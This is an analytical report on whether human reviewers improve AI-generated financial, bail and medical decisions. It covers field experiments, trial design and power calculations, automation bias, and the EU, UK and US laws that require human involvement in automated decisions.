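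Percentage fees can hide this from customers. At 0.3% a year, the average client in the study by Greig and colleagues would have paid about $2,300 a year for the whole service, including roughly two hours of meetings, while someone with $50,000 would have paid $150. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that fees also erased much of human advisers' advantage over general-purpose chatbots. Most of the chatbots recommended more cautious portfolios than professionals did, which could leave an investor up to £42,000 worse off for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. These figures are projections from the recommended portfolios, so they don't account for clients who might panic and sell.

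Having tutors supervise an AI might reduce the cost of human tutoring. Of the 17 tutors in the British trial, 14 said that LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them help several pupils at once. The trial couldn't measure this benefit, because tutors switched between supervising the AI and teaching by themselves during the same lessons. The team later ran informal simulations in which tutors handled more conversations with the AI's help. If a tutor can supervise four chats in the time it takes to conduct one, her cost per pupil falls by three-quarters, but she also has less time to notice that a pupil is getting frustrated. *Tutor CoPilot* cost about $20 per tutor a year, which is little compared with a tutor's pay, but it didn't save tutors any time.

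### Where the human made a difference

Human involvement seems to have mattered most when people had to do something unpleasant. Borrowers were more likely to promise payment to a person than to an AI, and more likely to keep that promise. Investors who had got to know a good adviser were less likely to leave after a loss. When pupils grew tired of the AI's questions, tutors noticed and let them move on. The human didn't need to know more than the AI about loans, markets or maths in any of these cases.

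The diabetes trial doesn't fit this pattern. Losing weight takes a year of unpleasant effort, yet participants did as well with an app as with a coach. One difference is that they had volunteered and wanted to succeed, whereas the borrowers hadn't asked to be called. Feeling obliged to another person may matter less to people who are already pursuing their own goals. If so, a bank's customers might need a banker more to keep them from selling in a crash than to help them open a savings plan they already want.

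The type of AI may matter as much as the task. Both AIs asked people for money, but the lender's read from scripts in a synthetic voice, while the language models that raised more for charity than professional fundraisers could reply to whatever people wrote. A human might not still collect 12 points more than a current AI after five days, although borrowers might still feel less bound by a promise to a machine, however well it spoke.

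The clearest effects of human involvement were on debt repayments and on clients staying with an investment service, both of which bring in money for the company that employs the human. The studies give only indirect evidence that customers gained too. For learning and health, which matter to people in their own right, the trials show that AI can help a professional or sometimes match one. They don't show how pupils or patients would have fared if nobody had checked the same AI's advice.

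## What a field experiment can and cannot establish

A bank cannot tell whether its bankers help just by comparing customers who see a banker with customers who only use an app, because customers choose between the two. Those who book an appointment may be richer or more cautious, so their investments would differ whoever advised them. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a computer to randomly assign the advice and label each customer saw.

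Groups of only about 40 people can still differ by chance. The team checked for such differences and found one between the Human-only and Human-AI arms, in how widely customers spread their first risk ratings. One difference among so many checks isn't surprising, and the team adjusted for it.

The experiment is also better evidence than a survey about hypothetical advice, because the bank's own customers made choices that could earn them money. But it differed somewhat from a service a bank would launch. Research assistants guided every customer through the task, so even people in the AI-only arm had a human beside them in a bank branch. Someone reading the same advice alone on her phone might miss the banker more, or might never have expected one. Customers also knew they were in a study, and those who agreed to take part may be more trusting than those who didn't. Randomly assigning participants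 to arms doesn't make them representative of the bank's other customers.

### Two kinds of advice, three labels

Adding a banker changes both the content of the advice and its stated source. To separate these effects, researchers would give customers either the AI's own advice or a version that bankers had revised. They would independently vary whether customers were told that the advice came from an AI, a banker, or a banker working with an AI. This design has six groups, and Yang and colleagues covered four of them.

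| | Label: AI | Label: banker with AI | Label: banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own advice | Branches | Empty | Empty |
| Advice revised by bankers | Online only | Branches and online | Branches |

Suppose customers gain 2 euros on average from the AI's advice when it is labelled as AI advice, 3 euros when the same advice is labelled "banker with AI", and 4 euros when it has that label and bankers have also revised it. Involving bankers then adds 2 euros, 1 from the label and 1 from their revisions. If the bank tested only the first and third groups, it would find the 2-euro gain but not learn whether bankers need to review the advice or could just sign it.

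The branch experiment compared only those two groups, so it could isolate the label's effect only for the four loans on which the AI and the bankers agreed.

Filling the other cells can mean telling people something false. Yang and colleagues considered giving branch customers the bankers' advice without mentioning the bankers, but decided against it because hiding who had the final say might be unethical. They did hide it in their online experiment, where they told half of the participants that the recommendations came "exclusively from one machine". That deception was less serious because the stakes were under a pound and no participant was dealing with her own bank. The Human-only label in the branches was also incomplete, since it left out the AI.

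Putting a banker's name on advice that no banker has checked would be worse, because customers would rely on a safeguard that didn't exist, and some might take a risk they would otherwise have refused.

A bank could fill most of the table honestly if enough bankers assessed each loan. About 11 bankers saw each of the 24 loans, and they agreed with the AI in the end about 70% of the time. For most loans, at least one banker will have endorsed the AI's recommendation, so the bank could truthfully present it as the advice of a banker who had worked with an AI. To label the revised advice as AI advice, the bank could look for a second AI that recommended the same thing.

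This only works if the chosen adviser is reasonably typical. If ten bankers rejected the AI's recommendation and one accepted it, telling customers only the one banker's opinion would be truthful but misleading. A simpler option is to tell participants beforehand that some descriptions may be incomplete, and explain everything afterwards. That makes the deception easier to defend, but it may make people suspicious of every label.

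### Advice that is sometimes wrong

The design also needs enough mistakes in the advice to show whether a banker's name makes customers follow bad advice more. Researchers can use past cases and give customers the money to invest, as Yang and colleagues did, so that the mistakes come from the AI and the bankers and don't have to be invented.

Deciding what counts as a mistake is harder. A three-year loan at 10% interest with a 10% chance of default is a good investment under the experiment's rules, even if the borrower then defaults. If researchers judge advice only by the outcome, they will count a customer who sensibly followed a recommendation to invest in that loan as too trusting. Using many loans helps because good and bad luck then roughly cancel out.

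Some mistakes are also easier to spot than others. A customer can notice that an adviser has rated a loan as very risky and still recommends it at a low interest rate, but she can't notice that the borrower is about to lose his job. Both mistakes cost her money, so an estimate of whether she ended up better off should include both. But a test of whether a banker's name makes her less critical can only use mistakes she could have noticed.

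### How many customers it takes

Ten choices by one customer are not ten independent observations, and how much they are worth depends on how alike they are. Let ρ be the correlation between choices made by the same customer. If n customers make m choices each, they provide about as much information as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent choices. For 87 customers with ten choices each, that is 870 if ρ is zero, about 458 if ρ is 0.1, and only 87 if ρ is 1.

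In the savings-bank experiment, allowing for correlation between a customer's choices made little difference to the standard error. It was 4.8 percentage points when Yang and colleagues treated every choice as independent, and 4.6 when they allowed for the correlation. They had already controlled for each customer's first decisions and attitude to risk, which may have accounted for most of the similarity in her choices.

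The standard error determines how small an effect the experiment could reliably find. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of producing such an estimate, known as 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. The smallest effect that this experiment could detect with 80% power was therefore

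(1.96 + 0.84) × 4.6 ≈ 13 percentage points

A 5-point rise in adherence could still matter to a bank with millions of customers. Detecting an effect that small would take about 580 customers (87 × (12.9 / 5)²), because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of customers.

Better use of the loans would reduce the number of people needed, because six of the ten loans contributed almost nothing to this estimate. The standard errors were smaller when two groups received identical advice on all ten loans, at 3.7 points for the two human arms in the branches and 3.0 points online. At those levels of precision, about 365 and 245 people, respectively, would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. The online participants may have been easier to study for other reasons, but giving both groups the same advice is probably cheaper than recruiting hundreds more customers.

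Testing whether the label's effect differs between right and wrong advice takes many more people than estimating its overall effect. If three in ten recommendations are wrong and the errors in the estimates for right and wrong advice are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 times that of the overall effect. With an overall standard error of 3 points, the two effects would have to differ by about 18 points for the experiment to have 80% power to detect the difference.

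More customers can't make up for too few loans. The published standard error describes how much the result would vary with different customers and the same loans. Suppose the banker's effect also varies from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging over four loans then leaves a standard error of 5 points from the choice of loans, even with a million customers. Combining this with the 4.6 points from the choice of customers gives a total standard error of about 6.8 points, the square root of 5² + 4.6².

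Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With a standard error of 4.6 points, an estimate must reach about 9 points to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, only about one experiment in five will produce a significant estimate, and those estimates will average about 11.5 points. This exaggeration can occur without any misconduct, as long as significant results are more likely than others to reach readers. It is much milder when the true effect is large. For example, if the true effect is 13 points, the significant estimates average about 14.5.

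The 15.5-point estimate from the branches is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The online estimate is smaller, at 7.1 points, which fits this explanation but could have other causes.

### Scoring an AI that never worked alone

Some organisations can't let an AI act alone even in a trial, because the law or their own rules require a person to decide. They can still randomise whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use such a trial to estimate how well the AI would have done alone.

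In the Dane County trial, the judge either released defendants without a deposit or required cash bail. Records contain outcomes only for the decisions people actually made, which is known as the selective labels problem. When the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have behaved well without it. Lenders face the same problem because they never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

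The savings-bank team largely avoided this by using old loans that other people had funded. The team knew how every loan had turned out, so it could score advice not to invest as easily as advice to invest. But the AI learned from repayments and defaults, which exclude applicants who never got a loan, so its record is weak evidence of how well it would judge them.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how AI recommendations change the number of mistakes a judge makes, even though the total number in each arm is unknown. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants. Without the recommendations, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With them, she releases 610 who behave well and 130 who don't, so she wrongly releases 20 fewer people. Nobody can count the people she required to pay bail who would have behaved well if released. But both arms should contain about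 the same number of people who would behave well, so if she released 10 more of them with the recommendations, she must have wrongly set bail for about 10 fewer. In all, she made about 30 fewer mistakes.

To compare the judge with the AI alone, researchers need only the cases where the two disagree, because in the others both are right or both are wrong. In the real trial, the judge decided 943 cases without seeing the recommendations. When she and the algorithm disagreed, the records show which of them was right only if she released the defendant. She did so in 195 cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail, but in another 89 she set cash bail when the algorithm recommended release.

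Suppose 40 of the 195 people got into trouble (an invented figure). The algorithm would have been right about those 40 and wrong about the other 155, so it would have made 115 more mistakes than the judge. If it was right about all 89 of the hidden cases, it would still have made 26 more mistakes, and if it was wrong about all of them, 204 more. The judge did better in either case, and we can work this out without having the algorithm decide any cases.

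Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range further by using data from both arms. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

The answer will not always be so clear. If the judge had been the stricter of the two, the relevant outcome would have been hidden in most disagreements, and the range might have included zero. The method also evaluates a decision only by what the defendant would do if released. It does not account for the possibility that some defendants would get into trouble even with cash bail, in which case requiring it prevents nothing.

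The method has a more basic limit for consumer advice, because it assumes that showing the judge a recommendation affects defendants only through her decision. That is reasonable if defendants don't know whether she saw one. A source label breaks this assumption because it can change what customers do with identical advice. A bank could use the method to estimate how good its AI's recommendations would have been without its bankers, but not the share of customers who would have followed them (a_A), because nobody in such a trial receives advice from an AI alone.

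### Results that age

The savings bank's customers made their choices a year before ChatGPT was released and more than four years before the results appeared in a journal issue. Many had probably never received advice from an AI. As people got used to such advice, the banker's advantage may have shrunk if customers had ignored the AI because it was strange, or grown if they had followed it out of curiosity.

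The AI has changed too. Yang and colleagues suggest that a human's persuasive effect might be smaller with a more accurate AI, but they could not test this with a single model.

Ben-Michael and colleagues' method partly solves this problem, because it can evaluate any AI that researchers can run on the old cases. The team used the bail trial to test a large language model that hadn't been part of it, and found that this model also did worse than the judge. A bank could check each new model in the same way. But the old cases can't show how bankers or customers would respond to the new model's advice.

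People also change while an AI stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial would need to separate. The invented figures below show how often four groups of bankers might judge a loan correctly in the sixth month of a trial.

| Bankers in month six | Right about the loan |
|---|---|
| Have never used the AI | 65% |
| See its advice for the first time | 72% |
| Have used it from the start | 68% |
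| Used it from the start and have just lost it | 61% |

The *immediate effect* is the 7-point gain from seeing the AI's advice for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the 4-point loss that comes with repeated use. The two add up to the *global effect*, a gain of 3 points over never having the AI. The *skilling effect* is the difference between bankers who have just lost the AI and those who never had it. Here it is a 4-point loss, which suggests that relying on the AI has made bankers worse at judging loans themselves.

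If the AI alone is right about 70% of loans, these bankers improve its advice at first but make it worse by month six. A short trial would measure only the improvement.

The savings bank's bankers spent about ten minutes on their ten loans, so the experiment measured something close to a first encounter with the AI's advice. Longer trials are uncommon. In the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median was 28 decisions per person, and three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used made-up scenarios.

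Even a long trial can miss some of the effect of constant AI use on bankers' habits if it shows each banker the AI's advice on a random half of her cases. Suppose constant use would eventually make bankers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with an AI that is right 70% of the time, whether or not it is right about the loan in question. That habit would add 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 points to their accuracy. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, bankers who see the advice half of the time develop only half of the habit, so the trial would capture only 4 of those 8 points. If bankers instead learned to ignore the AI, the trial would overstate the AI's usefulness in constant use.

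Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs many participants. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the average effect more accurately than the half-and-half design only with at least 175 decision-makers when the bias was strong, and almost 3,700 when it was weak. The savings bank had 27, so a single bank might have to rely on a rougher estimate, perhaps by comparing bankers' work in their first and sixth months.

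Reviewers may find it harder to stay alert as AI improves. A banker sees a mistake roughly once every four cases when the AI is wrong about 27% of loans, but only once every 50 when it is wrong about 2%. By then, she may have approved dozens of sound recommendations since the last mistake. A trial with a mediocre AI and ten loans can't show whether she would still be checking the advice carefully. A bank could find out by mixing old cases with known mistakes into her normal work, as long as it removed them before any customer saw the advice.

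Customers learn from experience as well, but the savings bank's customers chose without finding out how their earlier investments had done. Someone who loses money on a banker's recommendation might stop trusting bankers, or might decide that anyone could have made the same mistake. A banker's name could affect customers quite differently after several years of gains and losses than on a first visit.

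A large bank could keep its evidence up to date by continuing to send the AI's advice directly to a small random share of customers, if the law allowed it. With 5% of customers in that group, detecting a 5-point difference in adherence would take about 3,050 customers instead of 580, assuming each made ten choices and results varied as much as they did in the branches. Only about 150 of them would get the AI's advice without a banker.

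The bank would see at once whether customers followed the advice, but the loans in the experiment ran for three or five years. By the time the bank knew whether its customers were better off, it would probably have replaced the AI that advised them.

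## What the law requires, and which of its aims the evidence can test

A German bank could send an AI's investment advice directly to some of its customers with few legal obstacles. European law doesn't require a banker to review each recommendation. It protects people more strictly when a machine makes a decision about them, such as refusing a loan, and most of its rules on human involvement concern such decisions.

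### When a machine decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

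A bank that qualifies for one of these exceptions can therefore let software refuse a loan and make a person available afterwards. Otherwise, a person has to take part before the decision is made. Advice usually falls outside Article 22, because the customer makes the decision herself.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions or only gives people a right to object to them, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) describe in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, no exception applies, and 20 applicants would object to an automated decision. A person would have to take part in all 1,000 decisions if the article is a prohibition, but in only 20 if it is a right to object.

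The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated it as a prohibition in its first ruling on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

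After this ruling, a lender can't assume that a loan officer's signature means a human made the decision. But the court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as heavy, and reliance is hard to measure. A loan officer who agrees with the score in 95% of cases may be accepting it with little thought, or she may be carefully checking a score that is usually right. A lender could find out by asking its staff for their own assessment before they see the score, as the savings-bank experiment did.

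The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new section on *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". An official who signs everything would presumably not count as meaningful involvement. The Act also lets companies automate significant decisions more freely, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them ask for human intervention afterwards, so for most decisions UK law now provides for a human after the decision rather than before it.

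### A human on request

Two newer EU directives also let consumers ask for a human. One of them, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers consumer credit. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), it has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most loans of up to 100,000 euros. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether an applicant can repay, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects the application, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

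These rights apply whenever automated processing is involved, even if a loan officer made the final decision. Giving the loan officer a real role lets a lender avoid Article 22 but not the credit directive. The directive closes the loophole Green described, in which an organisation adds a human to escape a restriction on full automation.

The other directive covers financial services sold at a distance, for example online. *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023) gives customers dealing with a chatbot or another online tool the right to a human before they sign a contract. The service must be free and available during the company's business hours. After signing, customers have this right only in justified cases, such as major difficulties. The rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

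The legislators list "roboadvice", or automated financial advice, among the tools they had in mind. But the right doesn't apply where another EU law already requires a company to explain its product adequately, and they cite MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, as an example. The right therefore doesn't seem to cover most automated investment advice. The savings bank's customers would not have had the right anyway, because they were in a branch.

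The human's role in this directive is to help customers understand the contract. A company could comply by providing an employee who explains the AI's recommendation but has no power to change it, and who is therefore not in the loop.

### High-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

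Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people usually have to confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. A lender could probably comply with a "switch" instead of a "gate", in Baum and Laux's terms.

Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using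 an old credit model without complying with Article 14.

The annex includes credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and some uses in education, but not investment advice. The savings bank's AI might still be high-risk, because it produced its advice by estimating whether individual borrowers would default. If the bank launched the product, those estimates would look very much like credit scoring. Article 14 would then apply to protect the borrowers, and the customers in the experiment would benefit only incidentally.

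Giving a banker the final say might not change this. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance on AI in employment focuses on how much a system actually influences decisions, so an employer can't necessarily avoid the high-risk category by having a human formally make the final decision.

A separate part of the Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A bank must therefore disclose that its chatbot is an AI. But if a banker passes on an AI's recommendation, the customer is interacting with the banker, so this rule probably doesn't require her to mention the AI. Customers in the experiment's Human-only arm received advice in much the same way.

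### Investment firms and doctors

Securities regulators mostly hold the firm responsible for investment advice and let it decide how to involve people. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, a firm must check that its advice suits the client, and automating the advice does not reduce that responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms in a 2024 statement on AI that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Its guidelines on suitability ask robo-advisers to explain how much humans are involved and whether clients can speak to a person. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. None of this guidance requires a person to approve each recommendation.

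Some American states are much stricter about health care. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an AI deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. A 2025 Illinois law forbids AI from conducting therapy and requires licensed therapists to review and approve any treatment plan they use AI to draft. Both states require the professional to act before the decision takes effect.

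Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 that allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excluded controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors had to review 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could work by itself.

If doctors found no mistakes in the first 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or roughly 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand would have a 78% chance of not appearing in those 250. The state would need to keep checking a sample of renewals to find such faults.

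The rules put the human in different places:

| Rule | What it covers | Where the human comes in | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person | Before the decision, or on request afterwards under some exceptions | Applies since 2018 |
| UK version of the GDPR | Significant decisions about a person | On request after the decision, in most cases | Applies |
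| EU consumer credit directive | Automated credit assessments | On request after the assessment | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| EU directive on distance sales | Many financial services sold online | On request before the contract, and sometimes after it | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including credit scoring | Able to step in while the system is in use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
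| MiFID II | Investment advice | No review of each recommendation, but the firm is responsible | Applies |
| California insurance law | Refusing or delaying treatment as unnecessary | Before the decision | Applies since 2025 |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy and treatment plans | Before the advice reaches the client | Applies since 2025 |
| Utah pilot | Prescription renewals | Before the first 250 renewals in each drug class | Began in 2026 |

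### What the human is for

Lawmakers have at least four aims in requiring a human. They want decisions to be accurate, consumers to feel confident, someone to answer for the outcome, and the person affected to have a hearing. A human who serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. For example, an employee who explains a bad loan offer may make the customer more confident without making the offer better.

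Experiments test accuracy more directly than the law's other aims, and the results don't support a general rule that a human must review everything. Most of the bail judges who could override an algorithm made worse decisions than it would have, but merchants who corrected a demand forecast made it more accurate. The savings bank's bankers, who had only the information the AI had, may have made the AI's advice slightly less accurate.

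Human review on request may improve accuracy more than review of every decision, because people are more likely to contest wrong decisions than correct ones. Suppose an AI refuses 200 loans, 40 of them wrongly, and a reviewer overturns 40% of the wrong refusals she sees but also 20% of the correct ones. If she reviews all 200, she corrects 16 mistakes and makes 32 new ones. If she reviews only on request, and half of those wrongly refused ask but only a tenth of the others do, she sees 36 cases, corrects 8 mistakes and makes about 3 new ones. Review on request therefore reduces errors overall, even though she is no more skilled.

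Applicants can also tell the reviewer things the AI didn't know, such as that they have just found a better job. The savings-bank experiment couldn't test this, because its customers had no contact with the bankers. Review on request misses some mistakes. In the example, 20 people who should have got a loan never ask for a review. People who get loans they can't afford don't complain either, at least until the payments fall due. Similarly, a customer who gets bad investment advice may see no reason to call anyone until she has lost her money.

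An explicit aim of the directive on distance sales is to increase "consumer trust and confidence". In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, people followed advice more often when they thought a banker had the final say, but that banker had already reviewed the advice. The experiments don't show whether people would respond the same way to advice that nobody had reviewed but that they could ask someone about.

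More confidence in bad advice leaves people worse off, so raising their confidence is a good reason to require a human only if somebody also makes sure that the advice is good.

### Reasons that don't depend on better outcomes

Making someone answer for bad advice is a different aim, because it concerns what happens after a customer has lost money. Both the AI and the savings bank's bankers recommended investing in loan 5, and the borrower defaulted. A real customer who followed either recommendation would have lost 100 euros. She might want someone to explain the recommendation and, if it was careless, to compensate her. That is a reason to have a person responsible for the advice, even one who would never have changed it.

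This aim doesn't justify having a banker review every recommendation, though. The bank can pay the compensation, and its senior managers have much more control over the AI than a branch employee does. MiFID II's focus on the firm seems better suited to this aim than having a banker sign off on each piece of advice.

The right to a hearing depends even less on outcomes. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and the idea that nobody should be the mere object of a machine's decision. The legislators behind the credit directive seem to have had a similar aim, because the text published by the Council of the EU gives applicants the right to put their case but adds that a review "should not necessarily lead to the granting of credit".

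Courts let defendants speak before sentencing, and would probably continue to even if statistics showed that this rarely shortened a sentence. An applicant might likewise have a right to a hearing even if reviewers seldom changed their minds. If the hearing is only a way of correcting mistakes, a current language model may be good enough, since it would arguably listen more patiently than a tired loan officer and take any new facts into account. But it can't replace a human reviewer if the purpose is for another person to consider the applicant's case and take responsibility for refusing her.

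Experiments can show whether people really get a hearing, though not whether they ought to have this right. A regulator could give reviewers a set of past complaints and add to half of them, chosen at random, a new fact that ought to change the decision. If reviewers reached the same decisions with and without the new fact, the hearing would be a formality. This is a real risk, since the bail judges usually decided before the hearing.

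The right to a hearing also matters less for advice than for decisions. A customer who thinks a recommendation ignores her circumstances may still want to talk to someone, but she can decline to follow it, whereas a loan applicant can't overrule the lender. The case for requiring a human in investment advice therefore rests much more on whether the human makes customers better off.

Neither aim justifies human review however much harm it does. If reviewing every loan decision produced many more mistakes, the people harmed could reasonably complain that they had suffered so that others could get a hearing. A right to a human on request causes less of this conflict, because the reviewer leaves most decisions alone.

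### Should the law require a reviewer?

Policymakers could require a human reviewer, require evidence that the reviewer helps, or let consumers choose.

Supporters of a requirement can point to rare but serious failures. A trial with a few hundred cases won't reveal a fault that appears once in 10,000, as the Utah figures suggest. By the time a regulator notices it, the company may have dismissed the staff who could have stepped in. A requirement also applies to companies that would otherwise skip testing, and an inspector can easily check whether a reviewer exists. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, asked for less in its *Consultation paper REFIT consumer law digital fairness* (2023). It called for a "right to a human interlocutor", which would give people someone to talk to but not necessarily a reviewer for every decision.

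An inspector can't as easily check whether the reviewer is any good. The cheapest way for a bank to comply is to have one employee review a great many recommendations in very little time. Every bank, including those with poor AI, could then put a human name on its advice. Suppose that following the AI's advice is worth 10 euros to a customer at half of the banks and costs the customer 10 euros at the other half. If a banker's name raises adherence equally everywhere, the losses cancel out the gains, and the requirement costs money without leaving customers better off on average.

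However, we don't yet know whether a banker's name makes bad advice more persuasive. Even if it does, a banker who reviewed the advice and reliably stopped the worst recommendations could be worth having.

Strict requirements also make it harder to learn whether they work. In Illinois, nobody can lawfully run a trial comparing AI therapy with and without a therapist's approval. Researchers could still ask therapists to assess past or invented cases, but this wouldn't show how clients respond.

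### Should companies have to prove that review works?

Green would make organisations show that their oversight works before they rely on it. Organisations would then keep reviewers who help and drop those who do harm, and they couldn't use a reviewer's presence as an excuse for not testing their AI. Utah's pilot similarly made a company collect evidence before it could remove the human.

The outcome under this approach depends heavily on who has to prove what, because the evidence is so often inconclusive. In the savings-bank experiment, the bankers' recommendations were somewhere between 8 percentage points less accurate than the AI's and 2 points more accurate. The bank would fail if it had to prove that its bankers improved accuracy, or that removing them would not reduce accuracy at all. But if the law tolerated a loss of 5 points, the bank could remove them, since a loss of more than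 2 points is unlikely.

Accuracy would also be the wrong test if the banker's main contribution was to persuade customers to follow good advice. A regulator could instead ask for evidence on what customers earned, but loans can take years to repay, and few small banks have enough customers for a precise trial. Regulators could reduce the burden by keeping a shared set of past cases, including some that AI systems are known to get wrong, and testing every bank's reviewers on them. The test would need new cases from time to time, or banks would train staff to recognise the old ones.

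A rule of this kind should not apply to the right to a hearing. If a lender proved that its reviewers almost never improved a decision, it would have a good argument against reviewing every decision, but an applicant who believed in that right would not accept this as a reason to deny her a hearing.

### Should consumers choose?

One argument for choice is that people want different things. A nervous investor may be happy to pay $15 a year per $10,000 for access to an adviser, while her neighbour would rather keep the money. If both get sound information, there seems little reason to make the neighbour pay for reassurance he doesn't need. Choice also lets companies try different arrangements, so customers don't have to wait for a regulator to decide which is best.

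But customers would need to know what the human does, and they usually can't observe it. "A banker reviewed this advice" could mean ten minutes' thought or a single click. *AI and consumer protection* similarly points out that consumers often don't realise companies have tailored prices and advertising to them, so they can't see how someone is trying to persuade them. Disclosure doesn't always help even when people read it. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot persuaded people just as well when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

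The people who most need a human may be the least likely to ask for one, because someone who wrongly believes that a recommendation suits her has no reason to pay for a second opinion. Letting people choose an AI-only service also does not settle who should compensate them if it fails, so the firm would have to remain liable whichever service they chose.

More specific labels might help. A bank could tell customers that its bankers spend an average of four minutes per recommendation and change 6 in 100, along with how often those changes turned out to be right. None of the experiments with source labels tried this. It would be worth testing whether such figures make customers trust careful review more than careless review, or whether customers notice only the word "banker".

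EU law forbids companies that sell financial services at a distance from designing online interfaces that deceive customers. Putting a banker's name on advice that no banker has checked might well break that rule. Regulators could go further by allowing a bank to advertise human review only if the reviewer has the power to change the advice, has time to read it, and catches a reasonable share of the errors in regular tests. Banks that didn't meet these conditions could still offer AI advice if they presented it as coming from the AI alone.
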